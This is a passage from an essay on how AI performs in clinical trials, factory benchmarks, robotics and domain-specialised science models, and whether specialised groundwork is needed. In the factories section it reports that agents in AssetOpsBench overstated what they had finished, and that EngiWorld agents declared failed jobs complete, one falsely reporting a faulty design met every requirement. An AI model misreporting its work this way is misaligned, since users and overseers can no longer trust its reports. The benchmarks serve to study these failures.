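Getting clinicians to use the tool took a lot of work unrelated to medical knowledge. In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to press a button for advice, which they did in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct suggestions. Penda then made the tool run automatically and had to get the timing right. If a warning arrived once the patient was on the way to the pharmacy, the clinician had already explained the treatment and found it awkward to take back. If there were too many red warnings, clinicians might start to ignore them all. Penda also prioritized speed over the extra reasoning of slower models, because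 late advice was of little use.

### Patient outcomes

In June 2026 researchers reported a randomised trial of the same tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the trial as one of the first to test whether generative AI improves patients' health as well as clinicians' performance. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 to use the same record system without it, according to the medical education site ReachMD.

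The trial covered 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Treatment counted as a failure if, for example, the patient died or their symptoms had not cleared up. According to epocrates, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, and hospital admissions and deaths were similar. Reviewers again found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group, without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity warnings safe and appropriate, and nobody linked a serious adverse event to the tool.

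The broadcaster Michigan Public (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which does not match the raw percentages. The figure may be adjusted for differences among clinicians and their patients. Either way, the difference in treatment failures was not statistically significant.

The trial was too small to show whether the tool reduces failures. If the two groups were about equal in size, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.6 percentage points in either direction, and more because each clinician treated many patients. The failure rate was about 2%, so even a tool that prevented a quarter of all failures could go unnoticed. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that failures "are just too rare in primary care", and that a trial would need about 139,000 people. The tool costs four cents per patient, so even a small benefit would be worth having.

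The evidence for medical AI is stronger in breast screening. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), Kristina Lång of Lund University and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to have their scans read with or without AI. The AI is a narrow tool that gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest score and one reads the rest, whereas normally two read every scan.

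Radiologists working with the tool found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. They did 44% less reading and raised only slightly more false alarms. But screening can also find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers does not prove a benefit. The main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are found between two screening rounds and include those that the first round missed. In January 2026, Lång's team reported in *The Lancet* that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's goal of showing that reading with AI was no worse. It will take longer to find out whether fewer women die.

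Interval cancers are even rarer than the treatment failures at Penda. The Swedish team could still count them because much of the necessary groundwork was in place before the AI existed, including a national programme that invites women to regular screening and registries that record later cancers.

### From one hospital to another

A model that works well in one place may work less well in another where the patients or data differ, a problem called distribution shift. A well-known example is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the medical-records company Epic supplied to hundreds of American hospitals. In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

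Wong's team also measured how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Random guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but Wong's team found 63%. Differences in patients and record-keeping explain only part of the drop, because Epic and Wong's team also defined sepsis differently.

Later studies found both kinds of problem. Patrick Lyons and colleagues reported in 2023 that the same measure ranged from 55% to 73% across nine hospitals in one network, and was lower where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer. In 2024 a team at Michigan found that the model relied heavily on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. When the team used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the measure fell to 53%, so the model was of little use when a warning would have helped most. Epic has since revised the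 model and recommends that hospitals train it on their own data.

A general language model still needs some local adaptation, even though it is not fitted to one hospital's records in this way. Penda put Kenyan treatment guidelines into AI Consult's instructions and adapted it to the diseases its clinicians see. MASAI's results come from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each scan. In the United States, usually only one does, so the tool would save less work there.

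### Three explanations for the remaining gap

Medical AI may fall short because the models lack medical ability, because they work badly with people, or because nobody has yet collected the evidence that they help. Foundational research can make progress on all three problems, but faster on some than on others.

When the task is to name a disease from written information, lack of medical ability is now the weakest explanation, and the first premise is false. The premise is more convincing for tasks like predicting sepsis, where the training data partly recorded what doctors already suspected. Better data from many hospitals, with an agreed definition of when sepsis begins, would address that problem directly. Producing such data is the kind of foundational work that proponents of the slow view have in mind.

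Most of the failure in the Oxford experiment by Bean and colleagues came from poor interaction between people and the models. Better medical data sets would do little for a person who doesn't mention the important symptom. A model that asks about it would help, as would agreed tests that use real people, and it isn't obvious that either would take decades. Bean and colleagues collected their data in under eight weeks, and Penda replaced the first version of its system with a much better one in eleven months.

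The main problem at Penda is missing evidence. The tool improved clinicians' decisions, but nobody knows whether it improved their patients' health. Finding out will take trials rather than a larger model or a new model design. Foundational work could make those trials cheaper, for example through registries like Sweden's or early measures that reliably predict how patients will do later. Penda records more than 1,000 visits a day, so in less than five months it sees the 139,000 patients that Mateen's trial would need, ignoring repeat visits. The difficult part is enrolling them and finding out what happened to each one two weeks later.

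## What AI can and cannot yet do in factories and engineering

AI's results in industry have so far been as uneven as in medicine, even though quicker feedback should make industry easier. A factory can often measure a part minutes after making it, whereas the researchers at Penda had to wait two weeks to learn whether a treatment had worked. Models do well with paperwork and questions about data that is already organised, but worse with sensor readings from unfamiliar conditions, designs that pass through several programs, and control code for machines that share equipment. Robots have started to do well in trials, though most of the figures come from the companies that build them.

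### Documents and planning

A maintenance engineer deciding whether to repair or replace a cooling unit has to combine sensor readings, old repair orders, manuals and lists of known failures, which are often stored in different systems. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) turns this work into a benchmark, using data from four chillers and two air-handling units at a data centre. The team, mostly from IBM, spent 18 months with reliability engineers writing 141 tasks. The tasks draw on 2.3 million sensor readings and 4,200 work orders from 11 years of repairs. An AI agent answers using four assistants, which handle sensor readings, types of failure, forecasts and work orders. Another language model then grades the result against an expert's description of a good answer.

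One task is to predict how much energy Chiller 9 will use in a certain week. The chiller was off in the days before, so its recorded power is zero, and the right response is that the data do not allow a forecast.

GPT-4.1, the best of seven models, completed 65% of the tasks when it could see the result of each step before choosing the next, but only 38% when it had to plan every step in advance. In 122 cases, agents claimed to have finished more than they had.

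GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and its score depended a lot on how the data were arranged. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) moved the same records into a knowledge graph. This is a database that stores each machine, sensor and repair along with the links between them. GPT-4 then wrote database queries instead of reading raw files, and its pass rate rose from 65% to 82–83%. Many of the earlier failures had been miscounted events and invented equipment names, which database queries avoid. Newer models did about as well as GPT-4 on the reorganised data, so the gain came from how the data were organised.

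The two researchers work for a company that develops such a database, but their result is plausible. It supports the third premise, that groundwork closes the gap. It supports the fourth less strongly, because the groundwork was an eight-step conversion program, which need not take years to write.

Results also depend heavily on the equipment. Agents completed 26.7% of 15 further tasks about a metro train's compressors. Patel and colleagues report nearly perfect results on 42 tasks from a maintenance system already in production.

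AI companies are already selling tools for this kind of work. Kinney (2026), in *Anthropic launches ‘Claude for Manufacturing’*, describes a plugin that Anthropic released on 12 November. It has 17 skills, which are instructions for tasks such as quoting a price for a job, investigating a failed inspection, diagnosing a breakdown or reporting on production. It also connects to business systems such as Oracle NetSuite and Microsoft 365. Much of its output is draft quotes, quality reports and supplier requests, which a person can correct before anything happens in the plant. Errors therefore do less harm, which is a good reason to start with these tasks. The description comes from Anthropic, so it is evidence of the plugin's purpose but not its accuracy.

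### Sensor data and fault diagnosis

An assistant that answers questions about sensor data must interpret the raw signal, and it must also fetch the right interpretations and combine them. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Michigan and General Motors, tested the fetching and combining separately.

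One study used ultrasonic welding, which joins pieces of metal by vibrating them against each other about 20,000 times a second. Battery makers use it to connect cells. Four sensors record each weld for roughly a second. One small neural network uses the recording to classify the welding tool as new, worn or damaged, and another classifies the metal surface as clean, polished or contaminated. A language model calls these networks to answer questions such as which of eight welds shows the most tool wear.

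Three Claude models answered all 54 of their questions correctly in July 2026, while GPT-4.1 got 7 of 18 right. GPT-4.1 often loaded all eight welds at once and then named the first on the list, although the software kept only the last one in memory. A technician would have had no reason to doubt the answer. When the team allowed only one call at a time, GPT-4.1's score rose from 25 to 60 out of 60. A short script could have answered every question, so a perfect score is a modest achievement, but this part of the job no longer looks like an obstacle.

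The networks that interpret the signal are a bigger problem. The team tested each one on a condition missing from its training data. The tool network was right 92.2% of the time on a new kind of surface, but the surface network was right 56.8% of the time with a tool in a new state of wear, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three classes. This is distribution shift within a single welding process. More welds might help, since the whole data set has only 270, but a better language model would not, because it would only pass on the network's mistakes.

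General AI models learned language from an enormous public supply of text, but there is no comparable supply of factory data. Companies keep most of this data private because it reveals how they make their products and where they have trouble. The data also varies between machines, even those of the same design. Two such pumps can vibrate differently because of their age, their load or the floor they stand on, so a normal reading for one may be a warning sign for the other.

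Recorded failures are rare too, partly because a well-run plant replaces parts before they break. The records also omit things operators know, for instance that a sensor reads high after cleaning or that one supplier's metal behaves differently. Patel and colleagues reviewed a catalogue of 135 public industrial data sets and found only one with work orders or other information about operations. Only 53 mentioned how the equipment fails, and most of those covered one or two kinds of failure.

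Companies may have little reason to fix this together. In *How Do We Make AI Understand Our Factory?*, Krippendorff (2026) calls customised AI the next competitive edge in manufacturing. If that is right, a company that has recorded what its operators know will want to keep that record to itself.

### A fault in one part out of 10,000

Rare faults cause trouble even for a detector that sounds excellent. Suppose one part in 10,000 has a crack. The detector has 99% sensitivity, so it flags 99% of cracked parts, and 99% specificity, so it passes 99% of good ones. On average, 10,000 parts give these results:

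| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked parts | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Good parts | 99.99 | 9,899.01 | 9,999 |

In a batch of 10,000 parts with one cracked, the detector raises about 101 alarms, and 100 of them are false. A flagged part therefore has only about a 1% chance of being cracked. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one good part in 10,000, compared with one in 100 now.

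How much the false alarms matter depends on how the factory responds to them. If a worker can recheck a flagged part in a few seconds, 101 rechecks are much better than inspecting all 10,000 parts. But if every alarm stops the production line, the staff will soon switch the detector off. A second test of the flagged parts, with the same accuracy, would cut false alarms to about one for each real crack if its errors were unrelated to the first test's.

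Showing that the detector has 99% sensitivity also takes a long time. It would have to catch about 300 cracked parts without a miss before anyone could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%. At one crack per 10,000 parts, the factory would have to make three million parts, which takes more than eight years at 1,000 a day. A better model would not shorten this wait, so this is the most convincing case for the fourth premise.

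Engineers can partly get around a shortage of fault examples by making faults on purpose. The welding data came from a planned experiment of this kind, with 30 welds for each combination of tool and surface. This method produces examples quickly, but only of faults that somebody thought to create.

Tuning a process is easier in this respect, because every part, good or bad, provides a measurement to learn from. Tu (2026), in *Foxconn expands AI deployment with smart manufacturing across sites worldwide*, reports that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn has "initial results" from using AI in injection moulding, computer-controlled machining, mounting components on circuit boards, and production scheduling. "Initial results" could mean anything from a trial on one moulding machine to less scrap across a whole plant. Tu's account shows that Foxconn is using AI for these tasks, but not how well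 it works or whether productivity has risen.

### Design and control code

Engineering design looks more promising, since a computer can check much of it. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,301 tasks in 26 real engineering programs, covering areas such as mechanical parts, simulations, buildings and circuit boards. An agent works in the program and saves its files. A checking program then reopens them and tests whether the dimensions, connections and physical properties meet the requirements.

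The team ran seven models on 306 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 came first with 44.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6. All seven did worse when they had to click through a program's windows than when they could type commands. They were weakest in manufacturing software, which turns a finished design into instructions for cutting machines, and none scored above 12.5 there.

Agents almost always failed tasks that required several programs in a set order, succeeding in only 6 of 168 runs. In one case a drawing lost its scale between programs, and in another a table had the wrong column name. For four of these tasks, Gao and colleagues also wrote a version that let the agent choose its software and checked only the final design. The agents succeeded in 13 of 28 runs of this version, compared with none of 28 when they had to follow the prescribed route. So they could often produce the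 design, but not by following a workflow someone else had set. That is a serious failing in a company, because colleagues and suppliers need the intermediate files. Still, a lost scale or a misnamed column is an ordinary software mistake, and fixing it doesn't require a new theory or decades of data.

The stronger models also tended to stop too early. In 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, the agent declared the job complete. In one run, the agent cut a fluid channel into the wrong face of a part, then wrote in its final report that the design met every requirement.

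Control code adds a further difficulty, because a machine may not have finished what the code told it to do. Most factory equipment runs on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that read sensors and switch motors, conveyors and grippers. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper closes too slowly, the lift goes up without the part. The commands are in the right order, but the program doesn't check that the gripper is holding anything. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) likewise attributes agents' difficulty with long industrial tasks partly to the way later steps depend on the physical outcome of earlier ones.

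Kim and colleagues therefore run each program in a simulated plant, where devices take time to respond and sensors report what has happened. The benchmark has 100 tasks, tested under 473 combinations of task and conditions. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of cases when a task had one function or several functions within a single job, but in 24.5% when independent jobs had to share equipment. In the shared-equipment cases, its programs also broke safety rules in 65% of the runs that involved moving devices and 32% of those that involved handling material.

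GPT-5.5 had to write each program in one attempt without testing it, whereas engineers test their code. But the team tried four published methods in which a model checks and revises its code, and none consistently improved the results. One method produced a program that would not release a part until the receiving device confirmed it had the part. The device could confirm this only after the release, so the part was never transferred. The program still passed the tests that the method had written, because they contained the same error.

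A simulated plant would have exposed the error at once. With an accurate simulator, writing control code is close to a verifiable task, the kind on which models have improved fastest. But someone first has to build the simulator and compare it with real equipment, and Kim and colleagues have not yet made that comparison for theirs. They worked from 2,201 project files and other documents from real automation projects, many of them confidential, so outsiders cannot inspect the originals.

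A general simulator would still lack the details of a particular plant. In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, Kersting and Benndorf (2026), from the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, point out that existing code generators keep no lasting knowledge of the plant they write for. They propose an assistant that takes in the plant's own documents and leaves the engineer in control of every step with real-world effects.

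The industrial company Siemens advertises its Eigen Engineering Agent as able to carry out engineering tasks from start to finish, and as available to more than 600,000 users of its automation software. The number who actually use the agent may be far lower.

### Robots in real plants

Conventional factory robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. A robot foundation model is a large model, trained on many examples of movement, that turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. In principle, a robot that uses one can cope with objects in unexpected places.

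Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had a 96% success rate in a factory trial covering 200 tasks with Apptronik's humanoid robots. The figure needs some caution because it comes from Le Fil Robotique's *Gemini Robotics 2.5 de Google atteint 96 % lors d'un essai* (2026), a machine-written summary of another outlet's report. That rate would be impressive for a general system, but a production line may need a higher one. A robot that handled one item a minute with 96% success would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. That might be acceptable if the robot noticed each failure and tried again, but it would save much less labour if a worker had to come over each time.

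Speed is another limit. Humanoid robots were already working for carmakers in August, but people were still faster, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). That month, humanoids also beat human records in the 100 metres and the high jump, according to Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026), so a lack of athletic ability is evidently not what keeps them out of factories.

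According to DoNews' *老牌工业巨头，要做机器人背后的“卖铲人”* (2026), plants want a robot that keeps pace with the line, lets someone take over when something goes wrong, works with the other equipment and pays for itself. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes adapting a robot foundation model to a single packaging job in which objects hide one another and the next step on the line has strict quality requirements. It calls the gap between laboratory demonstrations and production significant, even for a task that is simple to describe.

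Siemens is developing robots for a job with a lot of variation, unpacking the boxed reels on which electronic components arrive, according to Daws (2026), in *Siemens robot foundation models unpack component reels*. ELEKTRONIKPRAXIS's *Physical AI automatisiert unberechenbare Wareneingänge bei Siemens* gives the volume across Siemens as about 5.3 million reels a year, in some 600,000 packages. Robots do not yet do all of this work. A robot that handled 99% of the reels correctly would leave 53,000 a year for people to deal with, but it could still be a very good investment. Daws also reports that Siemens is developing agents to schedule production, and that a digital twin, a simulation of the factory, checks each schedule before release.

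### Could one robot model work at every site?

Optimists expect most of the work at individual sites to disappear, because they think a robot model trained across enough places will learn the general skill and a new plant will only have to tell it what to do. The best evidence for this comes from homes. The robot maker Figure tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes, without first collecting data in each one, and had them tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour.

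The supply of robots that could collect more data is also growing fast. Worldwide shipments of humanoid robots reached nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, compared with about 18,000 in all of 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by DoNews.

Sharing data would also help with rare faults. One plant making 1,000 parts a day needs more than eight years to collect 300 cracked parts, but a hundred such plants together need a month. A manufacturer with many sites could pool data across them without giving any to its competitors. Foxconn may be able to try this, since Tu reports that it is building a smart manufacturing system to copy from site to site.

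But pooling works only if the faults look alike in different places, and the surface network in the welding study failed when only the state of the tool changed. Figure's result shows that data from elsewhere can replace work on site, but the improvement came from a special data set that somebody had to collect, and 56% is far too low for a production line.

Some of the work on site has little to do with the robot's skill. At a trade fair in 2026, Siemens showed a robot carrying a sample part to a machine tool, whose door opened for it. According to DoNews, the robot, the scheduling software, the data links and the machine all had to work as one system. eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) makes a similar point about data and interfaces in Spartanburg and Leipzig, where BMW is expanding its tests of humanoids. Training a robot model on more factories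 would not remove the need to connect it to the machines around it. Coding agents may soon write such connections cheaply, but the evidence from PLCWorld suggests that someone should test them before a robot relies on them.

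## Whether larger general models replace specialised training

The shortfalls in laboratories, clinics and factories would matter much less if the next general model removed them. The second premise in the case for gradual progress is that larger general models alone will not remove them. The best-known argument against this premise comes from the history of AI.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew a general conclusion from 70 years of AI research. The short essay's argument has three premises.

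1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so soon after a typical research project ends, far more of it is available.
2. Knowledge that researchers build into a system by hand helps at first. Progress then levels off, partly because the added complexity makes it harder to use more computation.
3. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows.

Sutton concludes from four cases that breakthroughs eventually come from large-scale search and learning. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Some 20 years later, programs that learned by playing against themselves succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed descriptions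 of edges and shapes.

The usual reply is that these cases shared conditions that much of science lacks. A Go program can play itself millions of times, and the rules determine the winner. Recordings of speech and photographs of everyday objects are plentiful. But where each data point takes a week of laboratory work, a faster computer does not produce more data. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts Sutton's record and asks what range of problems it holds for. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a partial answer for science, reporting that the clearest breakthroughs have clustered in fields with strong existing data infrastructure rather than in those with the most sophisticated mathematical models. The second part of this finding is consistent with Sutton's argument, but people had to build the data infrastructure.

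People also apply the lesson more broadly than Sutton does in his essay. He objects to building in knowledge by hand, but training a model on two million materials papers is learning, one of the two methods he recommends. The lesson is therefore a reason to expect hand-designed structure to lose its value, but a much weaker reason to expect that models can do without a field's data.

Two episodes from 2023 made many people doubt specialised language models. In March the financial company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and about half of its training text drawn from finance. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month, and researchers soon found that it did better on most of the financial tasks they compared. Later that year a Microsoft team got GPT-4 to answer 90.2% of a set of US medical licensing questions correctly. Med-PaLM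 2, which Google had adapted to medicine, had scored 86.5%. The Microsoft team changed only GPT-4's prompts, for instance by adding worked examples similar to each question, instead of training it further on medicine. Both episodes involved text tasks in fields with a large published literature, where a general model has the best chance of matching a specialised one.

### How to adapt a model to a field

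The most direct way to specialise a language model is to continue training it on a field's text. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of one), and continued training repeats this on one field's papers. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) describes Prospero, a model for inertial confinement fusion, in which a laser or another driver compresses a capsule of fuel until its atoms fuse. The team, from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the chipmaker NVIDIA, made Prospero by training an open model with 49 billion parameters on about 1.3 million documents. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to materials science, using 2.1 million papers.

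Continued training can make a model forget what it learned earlier. Partway through the training of one version of Prospero, the model's score on the general science test GPQA fell as the amount of fusion text grew, mainly because it left more questions unanswered. Later training reversed the loss. Chen and colleagues prevented most such forgetting by keeping 20% general text in the training mixture, after 10% proved too little in small trials.

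The next step is usually training on worked examples, which pair questions with reasoned answers. Prospero's developers used about a million, with 83% on general mathematics and science and some 180,000 on fusion. Fusion scientists reviewed 650 of the fusion examples, rewrote many and kept 450. Nobody could have checked all 180,000 that way, so expert time limits this method more than computing power does.

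In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The method can take a model beyond the examples people wrote for it, but because it needs a way to score answers, it works best on tasks whose answers can be checked. Radha and colleagues have left it for future work on Prospero.

With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, leaving the model unchanged. A laboratory can therefore add new results at once and trace a claim to its source. In the fusion study, retrieval raised the score of Gemma 4, a small general model, from 34.7 to 48.5 with one search system and 49.4 with another. GPT-5.4 went from 63.2 to 64.5 at best, a difference that could be due to chance. It probably gained little because it had already learned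 most of the useful information in the published papers. Retrieval could still help such a model with unpublished results.

### Tests on which general models win

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions from chemistry, biology and materials science. Most questions depend on an image, such as a spectrum, a gel or a microscope picture, and the team removed or revised any that a model could answer from the text alone. The 24 general models averaged 37.3% and the four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%. Gemini 4 Argon came first with 54.9%.

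The comparison is weaker than the averages suggest, because all four specialised models belong to one family, Intern, and differ from the general models in size and training as well as in specialisation, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the team work for Alibaba, which makes general models. The errors are more informative than the averages. The typical model made about a third of its mistakes by reading images imprecisely, and about a fifth by answering from a familiar pattern instead of the evidence. Training on more chemistry papers would not teach a model to read a value off a curve, and might strengthen its habit of giving the familiar answer.

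Astronomy allows a closer comparison because its specialised models have general counterparts of similar size. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 204 written problems from the US astronomy olympiad. GPT-5 graded each answer as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1). GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71, while AstroSage 70B, the highest-scoring astronomy model, averaged 0.33.

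AstroSage beat Llama 3.1 70B, a general model of the same size, by 0.07. But it only matched GPT-OSS 20B, a newer general model with less than a third as many parameters. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers, GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.49 and AstroSage 0.36. The astronomy training helped less than a better starting model would have. The problems are public, so some models may have been trained on them, which could inflate the scores of models trained on more of the web.

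The fusion study found much the same with 250 questions written by specialists. Prospero scored about 40 out of 100, up 10.7 points from about 30 for the model it started from, but Claude Sonnet 5 scored 69.2 without any fusion training. Inkling Small, an unadapted open-weight model, scored 65.9, so a laboratory that wants to run a model on its own computers would also have done better without the specialised one.

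Prospero improved by 18.4 points on questions that ask for an explanation but by only 4.4 on numerical ones. Calculation was the weakest area for every model. The judges found critical physics errors, such as a wrong equation or wrong units, in 58% to 71% of each model's numerical answers. Neither a larger model nor more fusion papers made the calculations reliable. Radha and colleagues advise other researchers to test what existing models can already do before paying for this kind of training.

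### A small materials model that draws level

The best result for adaptation comes from the materials study by Chen and colleagues. Their benchmark, FrontierMat, has 330 problems, most of which describe a real experiment without its outcome. One lists the strengths of carbon-fibre composites braided in several patterns, and the task is to give the strength of a composite braided in another pattern. Experts from universities and industry checked that the problems resemble their own work.

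Adapting Qwen3.5-35B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, raised its score from 36.7% to 55.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%, with a margin of error of nearly five points either way, so the two performed about equally. The adapted model uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so it is cheap to run.

Some of the gain probably reflects skill at this kind of test. On the 232 problems with several right options, a single wrong choice reduces the score to zero. Four of the five general models chose every right option but added a wrong one on 35% to 49% of these problems. GPT-6 Astra did so on 19% and the adapted model on 5%. The adapted model's training had included thousands of machine-written materials questions in the same formats, with a verdict on each option. Refusing to endorse a result that the evidence doesn't support is a scientific skill, but practice with the format also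 teaches it. The general models also had to answer without searching the literature, though they can search it in normal use.

In a trial with a much smaller model, Chen and colleagues added a stage in which a larger model, given the study's evidence, taught the small one to answer from the question alone. The small model then gained 23.5 points on new questions that the team had generated in the same way as its training questions, but only 2.5 on FrontierMat. The scoring rules differ, so the two gains are not strictly comparable, but most of the improvement evidently did not carry over to FrontierMat.

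Benchmarks from other groups suggest that the larger model's gain was partly real. The model scored 8.6 points higher on one materials benchmark and 14.0 points higher on another. It stayed at about 95% on a third, where it had little room to improve.

The same trial gives some support to the bitter lesson. The team had designed separate modules for atomic structure, for grains and fibres, and for whole components, because materials scientists think at these different scales. The three modules scored 0.4 points higher than a single module trained on the same data, a difference that could easily be chance. The training data helped the model, but the structure borrowed from human experts made no measurable difference.

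### The same biology data in a larger model

Shanghai AI Laboratory built Intern-S1-Pro, a trillion-parameter model trained on scientific data. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026, *Intern-S1-Pro*) compared it with Biology-Instruction, an earlier specialised model. Both had learned from the same data on DNA, RNA and proteins. Across 21 tasks, Biology-Instruction averaged 39.24 and Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.45.

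Intern-S1-Pro was better on 17 of the tasks, but two of them account for almost half of the average gain. The score for predicting how brightly a protein fluoresces rose from 2.57 to 78.14. Intern-S1-Pro was worse on four tasks, including sorting RNA molecules into families, where the score fell from 63.09 to 34.50. The team had also rewritten the data in more fluent language, so size was not the only change.

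Another comparison in the paper separates the effects of size and data more clearly. Kimi K2.5, a general model that also has about a trillion parameters, scored 10.7 on the same set of biology tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 10.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.0. All of them answered without extended reasoning, which may have lowered the general models' scores. Still, a small model with the data scored far higher than a huge model without it, and a huge model with the data scored highest. This is the clearest evidence for the second premise, and it also shows that a larger general model benefits more from existing groundwork.

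### Why the results conflict

The disagreement looks smaller when each adapted model is compared with a general model similar to the one it started from. The table gives the scores on a 100-point scale.

| Test | Comparable general model | Adapted model | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy (Lama and colleagues) | 26 | 33 | 71 |
| Fusion (Radha and colleagues) | about 30 | about 40 | 69 |
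| Materials (Chen and colleagues) | 37 | 55 | 54 |

Adaptation helped in all three cases. In astronomy and fusion, the starting model was about 40 points or more behind the best general model, and training on field text did not close the gap. In materials, the starting model was only 17 points behind. Whether an adapted model beats general models therefore depends heavily on the age and size of its starting model. None of the three studies adapted the strongest general model available, so they cannot show what specialised training would add to it. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, which led LifeSciBench in June, suggests that such training can still add something.

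The value of specialised training also depends on the amount and kind of field data. Published papers on fusion and astronomy are probably already in the training text of every large model, so training on them again adds little. Training on tables of measured protein properties may add more, because a model's earlier training data may not have included them in a form it could learn from.

Whether a larger general model can replace specialised training depends partly on whether a program can check its answers. If so, the model can practise on its own, and its developers need few examples from the field. Otherwise, they need expert judgements, which are scarce. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate research ideas based on their own papers and collected 25,139 sets of ratings. Large language models predicted these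 ratings poorly. They correctly identified which of two ideas a scientist had found more novel 53% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model with only 14 billion parameters, trained on the ratings, outperformed the leading judge models by up to 27%. It had an advantage because its training and test ratings came from the same survey, but the general models had no comparable source to learn from.

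Adapted models tend to do best on tests from people close to their developers. Intern-S1-Pro scored 55.5 on SciReasoner, a broad science test that shares several authors with it, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.7. On Han and colleagues' test, which came from a different organisation, Intern-S1-Pro was one of the four specialised models that averaged 25.0%. This can happen without cheating, because a group that works on certain tasks will collect data for them and write tests about them, while the group's formats and definitions are new to a general model. The high score is the relevant one for a laboratory that does exactly those tasks, but the outside test is more relevant to whether the model understands science better.

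### Language models and specialised predictors

All of these comparisons are between language models. A specialised predictor such as AlphaFold does a different job. It is designed to take in and produce scientific quantities, which language models handle awkwardly. A recording of brain waves or an earthquake may contain a million measurements, and a general model receives them as a long string of digits or a picture of a graph, either of which can lose detail.

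Intern-S1-Pro has a separate component for such signals, which divides a recording into segments according to its sampling rate before passing it to the language model. It scored 99.5 on one earth-science task, compared with 72.5 for the best general model tested. The general models were small or older ones, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the test and Intern-S1-Pro again have authors in common. The result still makes sense, because extra reasoning cannot recover detail that the model never received.

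Scientists already divide their work between general and specialised models. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a Google study published in September, combined a sample of 15 million Gemini interactions, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models and a survey of over 600 scientists. Scientists used language models for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models to predict, classify and generate data in their own fields. The tasks overlapped little. According to the survey, scientists used specialised models about as much as they used coding assistants.

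*LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) reports that data analysis and modelling made up 42% of the Gemini interactions and research communication 14%. In ChatGPT, reading and acquiring knowledge accounted for more than 35% of scientific requests in June and July 2026, and writing for more than 30%.

Codreanu and colleagues call general language models and specialised models complements. Strictly, that would mean that better language models make specialised ones more useful, but the small overlap in their tasks shows only that scientists were not yet replacing one with the other. Habit could explain part of this, and general models can take on more specialised work, as OpenAI's did when they designed proteins that bound to their targets.

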